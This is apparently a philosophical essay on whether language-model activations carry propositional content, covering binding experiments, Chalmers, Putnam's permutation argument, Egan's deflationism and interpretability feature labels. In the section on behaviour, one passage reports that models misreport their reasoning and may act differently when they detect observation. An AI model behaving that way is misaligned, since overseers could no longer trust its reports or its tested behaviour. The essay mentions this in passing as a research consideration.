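People and models can form far too many propositions for each to have its own feature, so a network must be able to build most of them from parts. Some propositions may still have their own features. Chalmers, for example, mentions a feature that may stand for the claim that some code is unsafe.

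Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt tested one way of doing this in 2024. Suppose that a model reads that Greg lives in Italy and Carlos lives in France. It keeps track of who lives where with the binding tags that Feng and Steinhardt had found earlier. The vectors for a man and his country have matching values in a "binding subspace", a set of directions that carries the tags. In a toy version with two such directions, the values might be:

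Greg (1, 0), Italy (1, 0), Carlos (0, 1), France (0, 1).

Multiplying the matching entries of two tags and adding the products gives 1 for Greg and Italy but 0 for Greg and France. The researchers used one probe to find the names, another to find the countries, and a third to compare their tags. They could then read off "Greg lives in Italy" without training a separate probe for that proposition.

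A shared tag shows that two things belong together but not how they are related. In a text about where people live, that is enough to pair people with countries, but "Greg admires Carlos" needs something to distinguish the admirer from the person he admires. Mathematically, this is easy. Let g and c be the vectors for Greg and Carlos, and let u and w be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that stand for the roles of admirer and admired. The network could then store the table of numbers

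M = g uᵀ + c wᵀ,

in which g uᵀ contains every entry of g multiplied by every entry of u. Multiplying M by u gives back g, and multiplying it by w gives back c. If Carlos admired Greg instead, the table would be different. This shows only that numbers can encode who admires whom, not that language models use this method.

Such a table also does not specify whether the network takes the proposition to be true, aims to make it true, or only supposes it. Another tag could mark the attitude, or the attitudes might differ in how later layers use the state. A state can also be true or false without having parts that resemble words. The states of Othello-GPT may together represent the board as being a certain way, as a map does, and Chalmers counts such map-like states as "generalized propositional attitudes".

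An interpretationist can ascribe a belief to a network without finding an internal state that encodes it. Chalmers agrees that a network can have propositional attitudes even if its architecture is not built around them. But a researcher who says that a particular activation pattern encodes a proposition needs evidence about that pattern, which good overall behaviour does not provide.

### Chalmers on quasi-beliefs

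In a later paper, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers separates the interpretationist's definition from the claim that it captures real belief. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes the central passage. A system has a "quasi-belief" that p if its behaviour is interpretable as that of something that believes p. Interpretationists offer this as a theory of belief, which Chalmers says most philosophers reject, but he offers it only as a definition of "quasi-belief". He also admits that quasi-beliefs are "cheap", because even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. In the abstract of a May 2026 lecture, he said that the language models people interact with are "at least quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires".

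Congdon objects that a prompt telling a model to play a villain can reverse its quasi-beliefs at once, so the term may better describe context-dependent predictions than a psychological state. This is a good reason to specify the context when ascribing a quasi-belief, but it does not make the ascription false within that context. In his 2025 paper, Chalmers had already compared a model whose answers depend on the prompt to people who have no settled belief about a matter but may still have beliefs relative to a context.

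When applied to an ascription of content, the definition is very close to a deflationary reading. Anyone who accepts that a model behaves as if it believed p can accept that it quasi-believes p without holding any view about its internal states.

### Permuting Dallas, Austin and Sacramento

Hilary Putnam argued that even if an interpreter found the right truth value for everything a network believes, this would not settle what the parts of its beliefs refer to. For example, a tiny network might have states for three cities and two properties. The interpreter can take each city state to refer to the next city instead, with the last referring to the first, and reinterpret the property states so that every belief keeps its truth value.

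| State | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | Dallas | Austin |
| "Austin" | Austin | Sacramento |
| "Sacramento" | Sacramento | Dallas |
| "in Texas" | applies to Dallas and Austin | applies to Austin and Sacramento |
| "state capital" | applies to Austin and Sacramento | applies to Sacramento and Dallas |

The combination of the "Dallas" state and the "in Texas" state is true on the usual interpretation because "in Texas" applies to Dallas. It is also true on the permuted interpretation, where "Dallas" refers to Austin and "in Texas" applies to Austin. The combination of "Dallas" and "state capital" is false on both interpretations. The other four combinations also have the same truth value on both.

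The method works for any number of objects. If π is the shift, each name that referred to x now refers to π(x), and each predicate that applied to the set F now applies to the set of all π(y) for y in F. Since π never sends two objects to the same place,

π(x) is in the new set if and only if x is in F.

Relations work in the same way, and claims built with "not", "and" or "every" keep their truth values because their parts do. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* summarises Putnam's example, in which "cat" might apply to cherries. Putnam also showed how to choose a permutation for each possible situation so that a sentence about cats on mats would be true in exactly the same situations as before. Its truth condition, taken as the set of situations in which it is true, therefore stays the same.

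The principle of charity cannot rule out the permuted interpretation, because that interpretation makes exactly the same beliefs true. Davidson accepted that the reference of the parts is not fixed. On his view, it could be correct to say that a model believes Dallas is in Texas, even though "this direction represents Texas" is true or false only relative to a chosen scheme of interpretation. That would be a strange result for interpretability researchers, who have much better evidence about the parts than about whole propositions.

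One reply is that reference requires causal links. Texts about Dallas activate the "Dallas" state, and people wrote those texts because of Dallas, not Austin. Putnam answered that this requirement is "just more theory". If we add "a state refers to what causes it" to our beliefs, an interpreter can reinterpret "causes" so that the added sentence also comes out true. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, follows Michael Devitt in rejecting this answer. On their view, an interpretation must fit the actual causes, and it isn't enough to make a sentence about causes true. Putnam can always ask what the words used to defend this requirement refer to. Lewis thinks this lets the sceptic win every debate but doesn't show that the sceptic is right.

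Lewis prefers a requirement that favors natural referents. The members of a natural class really resemble one another, unlike those of an arbitrary collection. Naturalness comes in degrees, so the class of silver things is more natural than the class of green things, which is more natural than most classes one could define. Lewis holds that the correct interpretation balances making beliefs true against assigning natural referents. The requirement also counts against quus-like functions, which change at an arbitrary point. Kripke's objection that simplicity is only a guide to the facts does not apply, because for Lewis naturalness is part of what makes an interpretation correct.

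With only three cities, this requirement does little to rule out the permuted interpretation, because the permuted "in Texas" applies to Austin and Sacramento, both state capitals. But if an interpreter shuffled thousands of cities at random, the permuted "in Texas" would apply to a scattered collection, while the usual one would still group cities by location, even though the borders of Texas are hardly natural. Naturalness is less useful for choosing between "the answer is known" and "this name is familiar", since neither is clearly more natural. Lewis would accept this, because he allows moderate indeterminacy between interpretations that have much in common and rejects only radical indeterminacy.

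*The Price of Inscrutability* describes a different problem with leaving reference open. The paper extends the permutation argument to allow words to change their reference from one moment to the next. But someone who reasons from "Dallas is in Texas" to a further conclusion about Dallas relies on "Dallas" referring to the same thing throughout. For a network, the analogous assumption is that a direction keeps the same reference across token positions.

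### Does interpretability need behaviour?

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) criticise the usual way of looking for attitudes inside models, in which researchers choose an internal state and check whether it has the features of belief, desire or intention. Friedman and Duede argue that such tests cannot exclude rival explanations unless researchers also study how the whole system behaves in varied surroundings.

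The main example is the difference between belief and acceptance. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Acceptances change with what is at stake, while beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts. A state that a probe identifies as a belief might be an acceptance, because both can affect the output and appear across many topics. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see how the model responds.

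Friedman and Duede compare the study of language models to neuroscience, where John Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. They propose varying the conversation, including the prompts, the available tools and the earlier text. In a study they cite, Jiayi Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on subjects such as banning single-use plastics, and had them choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models read about or debated the subject, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that this result is useful whether or not the models have beliefs.

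The best reply is that behaviour also leaves rival explanations open. Friedman and Duede themselves note that models often misreport how they reached an answer, and that a model might act differently when it detects that it is being observed. So two models could behave alike in every test for different reasons, and internal evidence might distinguish them. Lewis's interpreter uses both kinds of evidence, and Friedman and Duede do not object to this. They claim only that internal methods do not contribute the most. Their argument is stronger for attitudes than for content, since a belief and an acceptance can have the same truth condition.

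### The argument that language models contain no propositions

*Language Without Propositions* (2026) argues that current language models have no internal states that represent propositions, and uses this to explain why models make up facts. It defines a proposition by its role, as a separate unit that can be true or false, can combine with others, can be changed independently, and has been linked to the facts by training or design.

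The paper's main evidence is that stored facts interfere with one another. When Nicola De Cao and colleagues corrected a model that had given "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia, the model became less likely to answer "Moscow" for the capital of Russia. The paper proposes networks in which each basic proposition has its own direction, perpendicular to the rest, so that changing one doesn't affect the others.

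This evidence shows only that the weights do not store facts separately, which Ramsey and colleagues had already argued about their small networks. A state can have a truth condition even if nobody can edit it in isolation, and human beliefs might not be editable in isolation either. The binding experiments also suggest that activations can encode which person goes with which country while a model reads a text, regardless of how the weights store its standing knowledge. *Language Without Propositions* allows that models represent basic propositions in a form spread over many vectors, so its objection is to the format.

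The paper also criticises Chalmers for relying on middle layers, which it describes as a product of later training and editing. But in the Eiffel Tower experiment, Meng and colleagues traced the fact to a middle layer before editing anything.

A second argument in the paper starts from Davidson's principle of charity. If a model's outputs are false and inconsistent on a massive scale, no interpreter can treat it as mostly right, and so it has no beliefs. People make mistakes too, but the paper argues that they make them within a system of beliefs they can use to justify what they say. A model, on this view, produces true and false sentences by the same process.

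Chalmers replies that models consistently answer correctly on many subjects. Charity requires a background of agreement but allows for some error, and current models provide that background on most everyday matters. The fact that one process produces both true and false sentences is not decisive either, since the same visual system produces accurate perceptions and illusions. The paper makes a better point about training, that the most probable continuation of a text need not be true. This affects which beliefs we should ascribe to a model, but not whether it has any. Chalmers himself calls it "tricky" whether a pure language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world.

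## Egan's deflationary account and its critics

Interpretationism leaves open whether any single activation pattern has content. Frances Egan's book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) contains an answer for single states, which is that they are real causes but have content only relative to the purposes of the people who describe them. Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* (2026), summarises the view in three claims:

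- Treating a state as a representation does not presuppose a special relation between the state and what it is about.
- A state does not have its content essentially. The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.
- People always ascribe content for practical purposes, as a way of describing features of the mind that are not themselves about anything.

The first claim is compatible with causal links. In an online *Symposium* on the book, a reader objected that a state that Paris could never activate would be useless for thinking about Paris. Egan answered that many relations may hold between Paris and a brain state, some of which may be good reasons for interpreting the state as being about Paris. She denies only that the interpretation describes a further relation.

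Egan writes mainly about brains, but her account also covers networks. She explains in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* that a theorist posits representations in a network by treating patterns of activation in its hidden units as causes of some ability and assigning contents to those patterns.

### From physical states to edges

Egan starts with a device that adds. A "realization function" groups the device's physical states into types according to what they cause, and these types are the vehicles. An "interpretation function" then assigns a number to each type. The device adds if the states assigned 2 and 3 cause the state assigned 5, and likewise for its other inputs. Egan calls the assigned numbers mathematical contents.

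One of Egan's main examples from science is a filter in David Marr's 1982 theory of vision. The filter takes the brightness at each point of the retinal image, blurs the image slightly, and computes how the slope of the brightness is changing. The result changes sign wherever the brightness changes sharply. In mathematical terms, the filter applies the Laplacian of a Gaussian, and this description does not mention vision. The filter would compute the same function in an ear, or in a world where light behaved differently, as Egan points out in *How to think about mental content* (2014).

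An invented network component shows how the steps fit together. Suppose that a unit in an image network receives the brightness values a, b and c of three neighbouring pixels and outputs

a − 2b + c.

For a row of pixels with brightness values 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, copies of the unit centred on the four inner pixels output 0, 40, −40 and 0. The output changes sign where the dark half meets the bright half.

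| Part of the account | What it does | In the invented component |
|---|---|---|
| Realization function | Groups physical states by their causal role | Counts many patterns of charge in a chip's memory as the same activation |
| Interpretation function | Assigns mathematical contents to the vehicles | Assigns a, b and c to the inputs, and a − 2b + c to the output |
| Facts about the normal environment | Connect the vehicles with things outside | In ordinary photographs, brightness mostly changes sharply at the edges of objects |
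| Gloss | Describes the vehicles in everyday terms | "This unit represents edges" |

The environmental facts include a correlation between the unit's outputs and edges, but only the gloss describes the unit as representing edges. Egan calls everything except the gloss the "theory proper" and thinks it fully explains why such a component helps a system to see.

Egan gives several reasons for adding the gloss anyway. Researchers began with a question about seeing, and the gloss connects that question to their answer, which is about numbers and causes. It also helps them keep track of what happens inside a complicated system. Before they know how a mechanism works, they can use a provisional gloss to decide what to look for.

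### Error relative to a gloss

A gloss also lets people say that a state is wrong. Suppose a shadow falls across a plain wall, and the unit responds to its border as it would to the edge of a table. The unit has made a mistake if the gloss is "edge of an object", but not if it is "sharp change in brightness". On Egan's view, nothing in the network makes one gloss correct rather than the other. An engineer has reason to use the first to explain why a robot swerved around a shadow, and the second to explain how the unit works.

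Not every gloss is acceptable. In Egan's example, interpreting a system's states as representing the Dow Jones share index would be reasonable only if the states tracked the market, which would almost certainly require a causal connection. For the same reason, "Oklahoma" would not be a defensible gloss for a direction that responds to texts about Texas.

In the Karpathy case, "the answer is known" and "this name is familiar" both meet this standard as glosses for the suppressing features. A researcher explaining why the model named the wrong paper might choose the first, and one explaining what activates the features might choose the second. On Egan's view, these researchers do not disagree about anything in the model.

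A component can also fail in a way unrelated to edges. If a faulty chip makes the unit output 39 instead of 40, the unit has miscalculated. Facchin's *Troubles with mathematical contents* quotes a similar explanation from Egan, in which a hand overshoots a cup because the motor system has miscalculated a vector. But Kripke's question about the slipping gear applies too, since there is some function that the faulty unit computes perfectly. Egan can say that a − 2b + c is the better description because it captures the organisation that explains the ability, but that does not show that the unit ought to output 40 regardless of what anyone is trying to explain.

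### Contents and temperature scales

Egan compares ascribing a belief to measuring a temperature. An object at 20 °C has a physical property, and people use the number 20 to pick it out. This does not give the object a numerical property, and not everything true of numbers is true of temperatures. The number 20 is twice 10, for example, but an object at 20 °C is not twice as hot as one at 10 °C. (In Fahrenheit, the figures are 68 and 50.)

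In *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, Orlandi (2026) says Egan thinks that a clause such as "that it is raining" works like a number used in measurement. The clause picks out a set of causes inside a person, but the belief need not have the clause's grammatical structure. Similarly, if interpretability researchers gloss a state as "Dallas is in Texas", it does not follow that the state has one part for Dallas and another for Texas.

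Egan also applies the comparison to Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth puzzle. Putnam imagined a planet where the rivers contain a liquid that looks like water but has a different chemistry. Oscar, on Earth, thinks about water, while his physically identical twin on Twin Earth thinks about the other liquid, "twater". Egan says these two contents can pick out the same inner causes in the two men, much as 212 °F and 100 °C pick out the same temperature.

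The *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) objects that the two numbers denote a single property, the boiling point of water, whereas "water" and "twater" refer to different chemicals. This objection seems to misread the comparison, because the contents correspond to the numbers, which also differ, and the causes inside the two men correspond to the temperature.

Orlandi's stronger objection is that choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit seems more arbitrary than choosing which belief to ascribe, and that it is unclear what a change of scale would be in psychology. Changing the temperature scale never changes which of two objects is hotter, but changing the gloss from "edge of an object" to "sharp change in brightness" means that the unit's response to the shadow is no longer a mistake. Egan can accept this difference, since she thinks that mistakes exist only relative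 to a gloss. But the comparison will not persuade anyone who thinks that the unit either made a mistake or did not, whatever the gloss.

### Why the account is not a denial of content

Unlike an error theorist, Egan accepts "this unit represents an edge" as a gloss. She also distinguishes her view from fictionalism, because fictional objects cannot cause anything, whereas vehicles have causal roles whether or not anyone interprets them. She compares vehicles to genes, which biologists group by their effects and regard as real.

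Noam Chomsky comes closer to denying content. He thinks "edge representation" is just a name for a type of internal structure with a certain role in processing, and that scientists don't need to ask what it represents. Egan objects that intelligent systems have many internal states between input and output, and surely not all of them are representations. She also thinks scientists need some notion of content to show that their theories are about abilities like seeing, which people describe in terms of content.

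Boghossian's argument against error theory does not apply to Egan, because she does not call all ascriptions of truth conditions false. She can say that a state has different truth conditions relative to different glosses. She also does not have to accept non-factualism, because there are facts about which content a gloss assigns and whether the state tracks what the gloss mentions.

The account also faces a regress if it applies to everyone's mind. People give glosses for a purpose, and a purpose is a state with content. If that content also exists only relative to a gloss, someone must have had a purpose in giving that gloss too, and so on. Facchin remarks that the interests behind everyday contents are as contentful as anything could be. Egan answers that these interests affect only the gloss, so the theory proper does not rely on unexplained meaning. This answer protects the science but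 does not explain where the interests get their content. As with fictionalism, someone who applies the account only to networks can set this question aside.

### Finding the vehicles

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* (2026), argue that Egan cannot be both a realist about vehicles and a pragmatist about content. Neuroscientists identify a vehicle by looking for a signal that correlates with something, such as the onset of a cue, and provisionally taking that thing to be what the signal represents. As results come in, they revise their view of both the vehicle and its content, and may decide that the vehicle is a whole population of cells rather than a single cell. Mace and Roskies conclude that content is part of the theory, and that excluding it is a verbal manoeuvre to avoid explaining it.

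Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, answers that the cue is an experimental variable, not a content. Its causal connection with the signal is part of the theory. The dispute is over whether such connections fully determine content or explanatory goals are also needed. Egan accepts that a provisional content can help researchers find a vehicle, but denies that this makes the content an essential property of that vehicle.

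Egan had given a similar answer to William Bechtel, who argued that research on place cells, which fire when a rat is in a particular place, aimed to discover what the cells represent. She thought the research's achievement was finding out which conditions make a cell fire and how its firing affects the rat's behaviour. A reader of her precis objected that theorists must begin with an ability, such as catching prey, that they already describe in terms of content. Egan agreed, but replied that their explanation of the ability need not use those terms.

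Part of this dispute is easier to settle for neural networks, because researchers can read every value in an activation vector. But they still have to choose directions in activation space. Training a probe on different labels would produce a different direction, and methods that use no labels can divide the same activations in more than one way.

Egan's reply works for the edge unit, where the experimental variable is brightness, but less well for the "Texas" direction, where the variable is whether a text is about Texas. That is a fact about content, though the content is the text's and not the direction's. Someone who is deflationary only about network states can accept this, but someone who wants a theory entirely free of content would have to describe the relevant texts as strings of characters, and no such description would be simple.

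Mace and Roskies suspect that Egan's view will collapse either into robust realism or into pragmatism about vehicles as well as contents. They cite Rosa Cao as a pragmatist about both. For Cao, a state is a representation if people can repeatedly pick it out with some probe and if manipulating it has the effects that a representation of that kind should have. The first condition makes a state's status as a representation relative to a probe, and the second excludes artificial candidates that a probe can detect but that don't produce those effects when manipulated.

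Cao applies this to both brains and deep networks, and it closely matches the work of researchers who follow a probe with an intervention. It is also easier to defend than Egan's realism when the vehicles are directions, because researchers' methods and labels help determine which directions they find. But the effects of changing a direction do not depend on how anyone found it, so a realist can still treat much of what Cao's second condition covers as objective fact.

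Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, asks what talk of representation enables scientists to do, without first asking what representation is. He answers that it helps them use the structure of one domain as a model of another. Someone who found a strange computer on a beach would think of its electrical signals as 1s and 0s so that they could use logic as a model of its circuits. Researchers have similarly used an irregularity in the moon's motion as a model of the pin-and-slot device in the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical calculator. Richmond thinks this works whether or not the device really represents the moon.

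### Coarse content

Egan motivates her view partly with cases like the frog's, where theories of content give conflicting answers. Orlandi finds this unpersuasive, as does William Ramsey in *Defending Representation Realism* (2021). Orlandi argues that even if nobody can specify exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it does not follow that they represent nothing or that their content depends on anyone's interests. Some contents are much more plausible than others, given how the mechanism works and where the animal lives.

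Egan requires precision because she thinks a state without a determinate accuracy condition cannot misrepresent. But coarse content still allows some definite errors. If a frog snaps when nothing is there, its state is wrong whether it represents a fly, food or a small dark thing. A realist could therefore accept that only some questions about error have answers, and the question about Karpathy may not be one of them.

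Egan's remaining main reason is that the theory proper explains success without mentioning everyday content. Orlandi replies that realists will ask why a description in terms of content picks out the right causes. Realists can answer that the system has states with that content. For the edge unit, however, the environmental facts already explain this. Sharp changes in brightness usually occur at edges, and the unit responds to sharp changes. It is hard to see what the realist's answer adds.

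Orlandi also thinks Egan begs the question when she says the same kind of state could have had a different content. The ear might contain a filter that computes the same function as Marr's filter in the eye, but whether the two filters' states are of the same kind depends on whether content helps to determine kinds. The same barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures.

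Mohan Matthen, in *Representationalism Defended*, also accepted mathematical content but denied that everyday content is only a gloss. Egan (2014) replied that everyday contents have several important uses but that the theory does not classify mechanisms by them. Mechanisms can be classified consistently with or without everyday content, but engineers who reuse a trained layer in a network with a different task would normally call it the same layer, which fits Egan's approach better.

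### Presidents and logic gates

Facchin argues that mathematical content is indeterminate too. Suppose a device adds numbers from 1 to 9. Someone could instead interpret its states as representing US presidents, in order of office. When the device computes 7 + 9 = 16, it would then go from Andrew Jackson and William Henry Harrison to Abraham Lincoln. The physical process is the same on both interpretations.

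In *On Egan's Conception of Computation* (2026), Shagrir reports Egan's answer that such deviant interpretations explain nothing. The role of mathematical content, on Egan's account, is to characterise the causal organisation behind an ability, and an interpretation in terms of presidents does not help with that. Shagrir then describes a gate for which two interpretations both seem to explain something. The gate's output is low if both inputs are low, and high otherwise.

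In one robot arm, touching either of two sensors sends a high voltage to a gate, and a high output from the gate moves the arm. The arm moves if anything touches either sensor, so people would say the gate computes OR. In another arm with the same gate, touching a sensor sends a low voltage, and a low output moves the arm. This arm moves only if something touches both sensors, so people would say the gate computes AND. Shagrir thinks that what the voltages represent, such as pressure on the left side of the arm, determines which function the gate computes.

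Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the difference between the two arms is causal. On her view, what the gate does at each voltage fully determines its computation, and facts about representation are not needed. She seems right that the causes explain the movements. But if they explain everything, the words "AND" and "OR" are only convenient labels, and mathematical content looks like another gloss.

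Shagrir warns of this result, and Orlandi doubts that a mapping onto numbers is content at all. Egan nearly agrees, since she sees "little point in asking whether the structures really represent specific vectors". A deflationist could go further and treat all content as a gloss on causes, and would lose little by doing so.

*Author's Reply to Frances Egan* raises a different doubt, about whether neural activity implements the functions that scientists ascribe to it. Egan responded by asking whether the argument also applied to artificial systems. It seems much weaker there, because a digital network carries out the arithmetic in its specification, apart from rounding.

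Facchin also argues that mathematical content fails to explain certain errors that image classifiers share. Changing an image too slightly for people to notice, sometimes by a single pixel, can make a classifier confidently give it the wrong label. Other classifiers are likely to give the altered image the same wrong label, even if they have different weights and numbers of layers, and so different mathematical contents.

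Researchers often explain these errors by mentioning what the networks represent. Zhou and Firestone found in 2019 that people could guess a machine's wrong labels at rates well above chance. They suggested that the networks do not distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A plush toy, for example, may look like a tiger without appearing to be one.

Facts about the environment might explain the pattern instead. Facchin doubts this, because the errors carry over between networks with different training data. But different collections of ordinary photographs share many regularities. Ilyas and colleagues, whom Facchin cites, proposed that classifiers rely on image patterns that correlate with the correct label but that a slight alteration can disrupt. Egan could include these correlations among the environmental facts. Facchin points out that what counts as a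 slight alteration depends on what people find similar. This brings human representations into the explanation, but it doesn't bring in representations in the network.

### What content is for

If the theory proper explains everything, content may seem pointless. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin press this objection in *Deflating deflationism about mental representation*. In 2013 they offered theorists three options: give up content, hope for a naturalistic theory of it, or accept it as a basic feature of the world. They chose the first for simple forms of cognition. Egan proposes a fourth option, keeping content but confining it to the gloss.

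Ramsey raised a related worry in 2007, when he argued that a theory of representation should not explain representations away by reducing them to "mere causal relays". In his later paper, he argued that deflationary views either fail to capture scientific practice or collapse into realism or eliminativism.

Egan rejects the demand that an explanation of representation must keep using the notion of representation. Biochemists explained life in terms of molecules, without the vital force that people had believed in. If scientists are to explain representation without presupposing it, their account must at some point stop using the notion. What remains may well look like causal relays. The gloss then relates these relays to the ability that people wanted to understand.

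Egan also denies that content causes anything. Content seems relevant to what a state does because people choose contents that highlight some of the state's causes and effects. For example, calling the frog's state "fly" emphasises what produces it, while calling it "frog food" emphasises the nutritional benefit to the frog.

Egan concedes a good deal to Hutto and Myin, since content has no causal role in her account. Interpretability research offers a practical reason to keep attributing content anyway. Because researchers had labeled one group of features "Texas", they had reason to try replacing it with a "California" group. With only a list of numbered components and their effects, they would not have known which of millions of features to try.

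Chirimuuta, in *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal* (2026), accepts Egan's account of how scientists talk but resists extending it to everyday thought. Egan writes that if science explains our cognitive abilities, content "will eventually drop out of the account". Chirimuuta, drawing on the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, replies that such explanations mention only causes from the outset. The method requires leaving out meanings and reasons, so their absence is not a discovery and does not show that meanings are less real than causes.

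In *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan answers that nobody has to choose between the scientific and everyday pictures. People use everyday psychology both to predict behaviour and to judge whether it is rational, and she doubts that one can always separate the two uses cleanly.

Chirimuuta's argument suggests a way to be deflationary about the content of activation vectors but not about the content of people's beliefs. People ascribed beliefs to one another, and asked for reasons, long before neuroscience existed. Talk of what an activation vector represents arose only from attempts to explain how networks work, and Chirimuuta agrees that Egan can deflate talk of that kind.

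## Content in feature labels and circuit reports

On Frances Egan's account, people attach content to an internal state as a gloss on its causes and effects. Interpretability researchers now attach such glosses, in the form of short labels, to thousands or millions of features. A language model usually writes the labels, and published accounts of how a model reached an answer consist largely of these labels joined by arrows.

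### How researchers make a label

Researchers run a large collection of text through a language model and its sparse autoencoder and record where and how strongly each feature activates. A person or, more often, a second language model then reads the passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it, such as "references to coffee". To score the description, researchers give it to a language model with new passages and ask it to predict how strongly the feature will activate on each. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*).

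Suppose a feature is strongly active on "coffee" and less active on "coffin", and researchers score two labels for it on four passages.

| Passage | Actual activation | Predicted from "coffee" | Predicted from "words starting with coff-" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a coffee shop | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| an oak coffin | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| a double espresso | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| a wide river | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a for the actual and p for the predicted values, and a bar for the mean, the correlation is

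r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²).

This gives 16/√(44 × 64) ≈ 0.30 for "coffee" and 48/√(44 × 64) ≈ 0.90 for "words starting with coff-". If the researchers had tested only the coffee shop and river passages, both labels would have scored 1. A high score is therefore weak evidence for a label unless the test includes passages chosen to distinguish it from rival labels.

The scoring method also favors one answer to Fodor's disjunction problem. If a feature labeled "coffee" is also active on a coffin, the label loses points, and "coffee or coffins" would score better. The method never counts the activation as a mistake by the feature. It measures how well the label predicts the feature's activations, and a deflationary reading of the label requires nothing more. The claim that the feature means coffee and misrepresents the coffin needs a different kind of evidence.

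In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) worry that language models both write and judge the descriptions of autoencoder features. A typical autoencoder has 16,384 to 262,144 features, while researchers who check descriptions by hand often look at around a hundred. Different models can write contradictory descriptions of the same feature, and different scores can disagree about the same description. Nobody has a list of correct descriptions to settle these cases, so Kim and colleagues use agreement among several models and scores as a rough guide and ask people to inspect the doubtful features.

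They also separate faults in the description from faults in the feature. Calling the invented feature "coffee" would be "missed syntax", because the description leaves out a shared pattern of spelling. Kim and colleagues attribute the fault to the autoencoder when a feature activates on passages with nothing in common, or when features divide one concept between them at an arbitrary boundary. But they count a boundary as arbitrary when people can find no concept that matches it, so the standard depends on which concepts people can find.

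### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues investigated whether Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" by first identifying the state as Texas, or simply because its training data contained similar sentences. They built a replacement model that substitutes features people can label for most of the original neurons. It uses the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between token positions. "Error nodes" make up the remaining difference between the two models. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but they indicate how much the explanation leaves out.

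The researchers used the replacement model to compute an attribution graph, a diagram whose points are features and whose arrows show how features affected one another on this prompt. They removed the points and arrows that made little difference, and grouped related features by hand under labels such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". In the simplified diagram, "Dallas" promotes "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin". The diagram also shows a shortcut to "Austin".

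The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activity. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "Dallas" made the model name other state capitals, and inhibiting "say a capital" made it finish the sentence with something other than a capital. The researchers also tested the graph by swapping in "California" features from the Oakland prompt, which made the model answer "Sacramento".

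The researchers chose the labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust either to fit the results. Some of the agreement was guaranteed, because their technique holds activations before a chosen layer at set values, and direct effects on features in those layers therefore have to match the graph. So they give most weight to changes in the model's output. They report that their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they selected successful cases to publish. The Dallas experiment is good evidence that a model can take such an intermediate step, but not that it usually does.

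### Rewriting the claims as causes and effects

Lindsey and colleagues summarise the experiment by saying that one can see and manipulate a step where the model "represents 'Texas'". The table gives versions of this claim and others like it that don't mention what any state represents. T is the group active on texts about Texas, D the group active on texts about Dallas, and C the group found with the Oakland prompt.

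| Claim about content | The same finding as causes and effects |
|---|---|
| The model works out that Dallas is in Texas | Activity in D raises activity in T |
| It infers that the capital is Austin | T and the "capital" features together make "Austin" more probable |
| It also takes a shortcut | D makes "Austin" more probable by a path that bypasses T |
| Replacing its representation of Texas with one of California changes its answer | Inhibiting T and activating C makes the model output "Sacramento" |

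The right-hand column keeps everything the researchers need for prediction and steering, including a way to find C without the word "California". They can change the city in the prompt and look for the group that replaces T in the graph. In the swaps that needed a stronger intervention, the new features did not correspond to a US state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit less naturally into the circuit. A deflationist can report the same pattern by describing the texts on which the features are active.

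The rewriting leaves out the claim that the model got something right or wrong. Readers can still call the printed word "Austin" correct, because they know English and geography. The left-hand column also implies that an intermediate step was correct, since Dallas is in Texas. After the swap, someone who ascribes content can say that the model wrongly took Dallas to be in California and then correctly named California's capital. The causal description is that C and the "capital" features made "Sacramento" more probable, as they do on the Oakland prompt, which does not make the first step a mistake or the second a sound inference.

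Comparing what happened with what usually happens can reveal some of a model's mistakes, but not the ones it always makes. If a model answers "Oklahoma City" because a group for Oklahoma was active where T normally would be, the causal description shows how this run differed from the others. If the model always placed Dallas in Oklahoma, there would be no such difference, but we would still want to say that it was wrong about Dallas.

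We can restore the verdict by adding a standard, for instance that T ought to be active only when the place in question is in Texas. A deflationist says that researchers supply this standard, while a robust realist has to find it in the network, perhaps in what training selected T to do.

### A laboratory report from 2026

Some newer methods produce whole passages of English instead of short labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation vector into a written description. The second estimates the vector from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the estimate close to the original.

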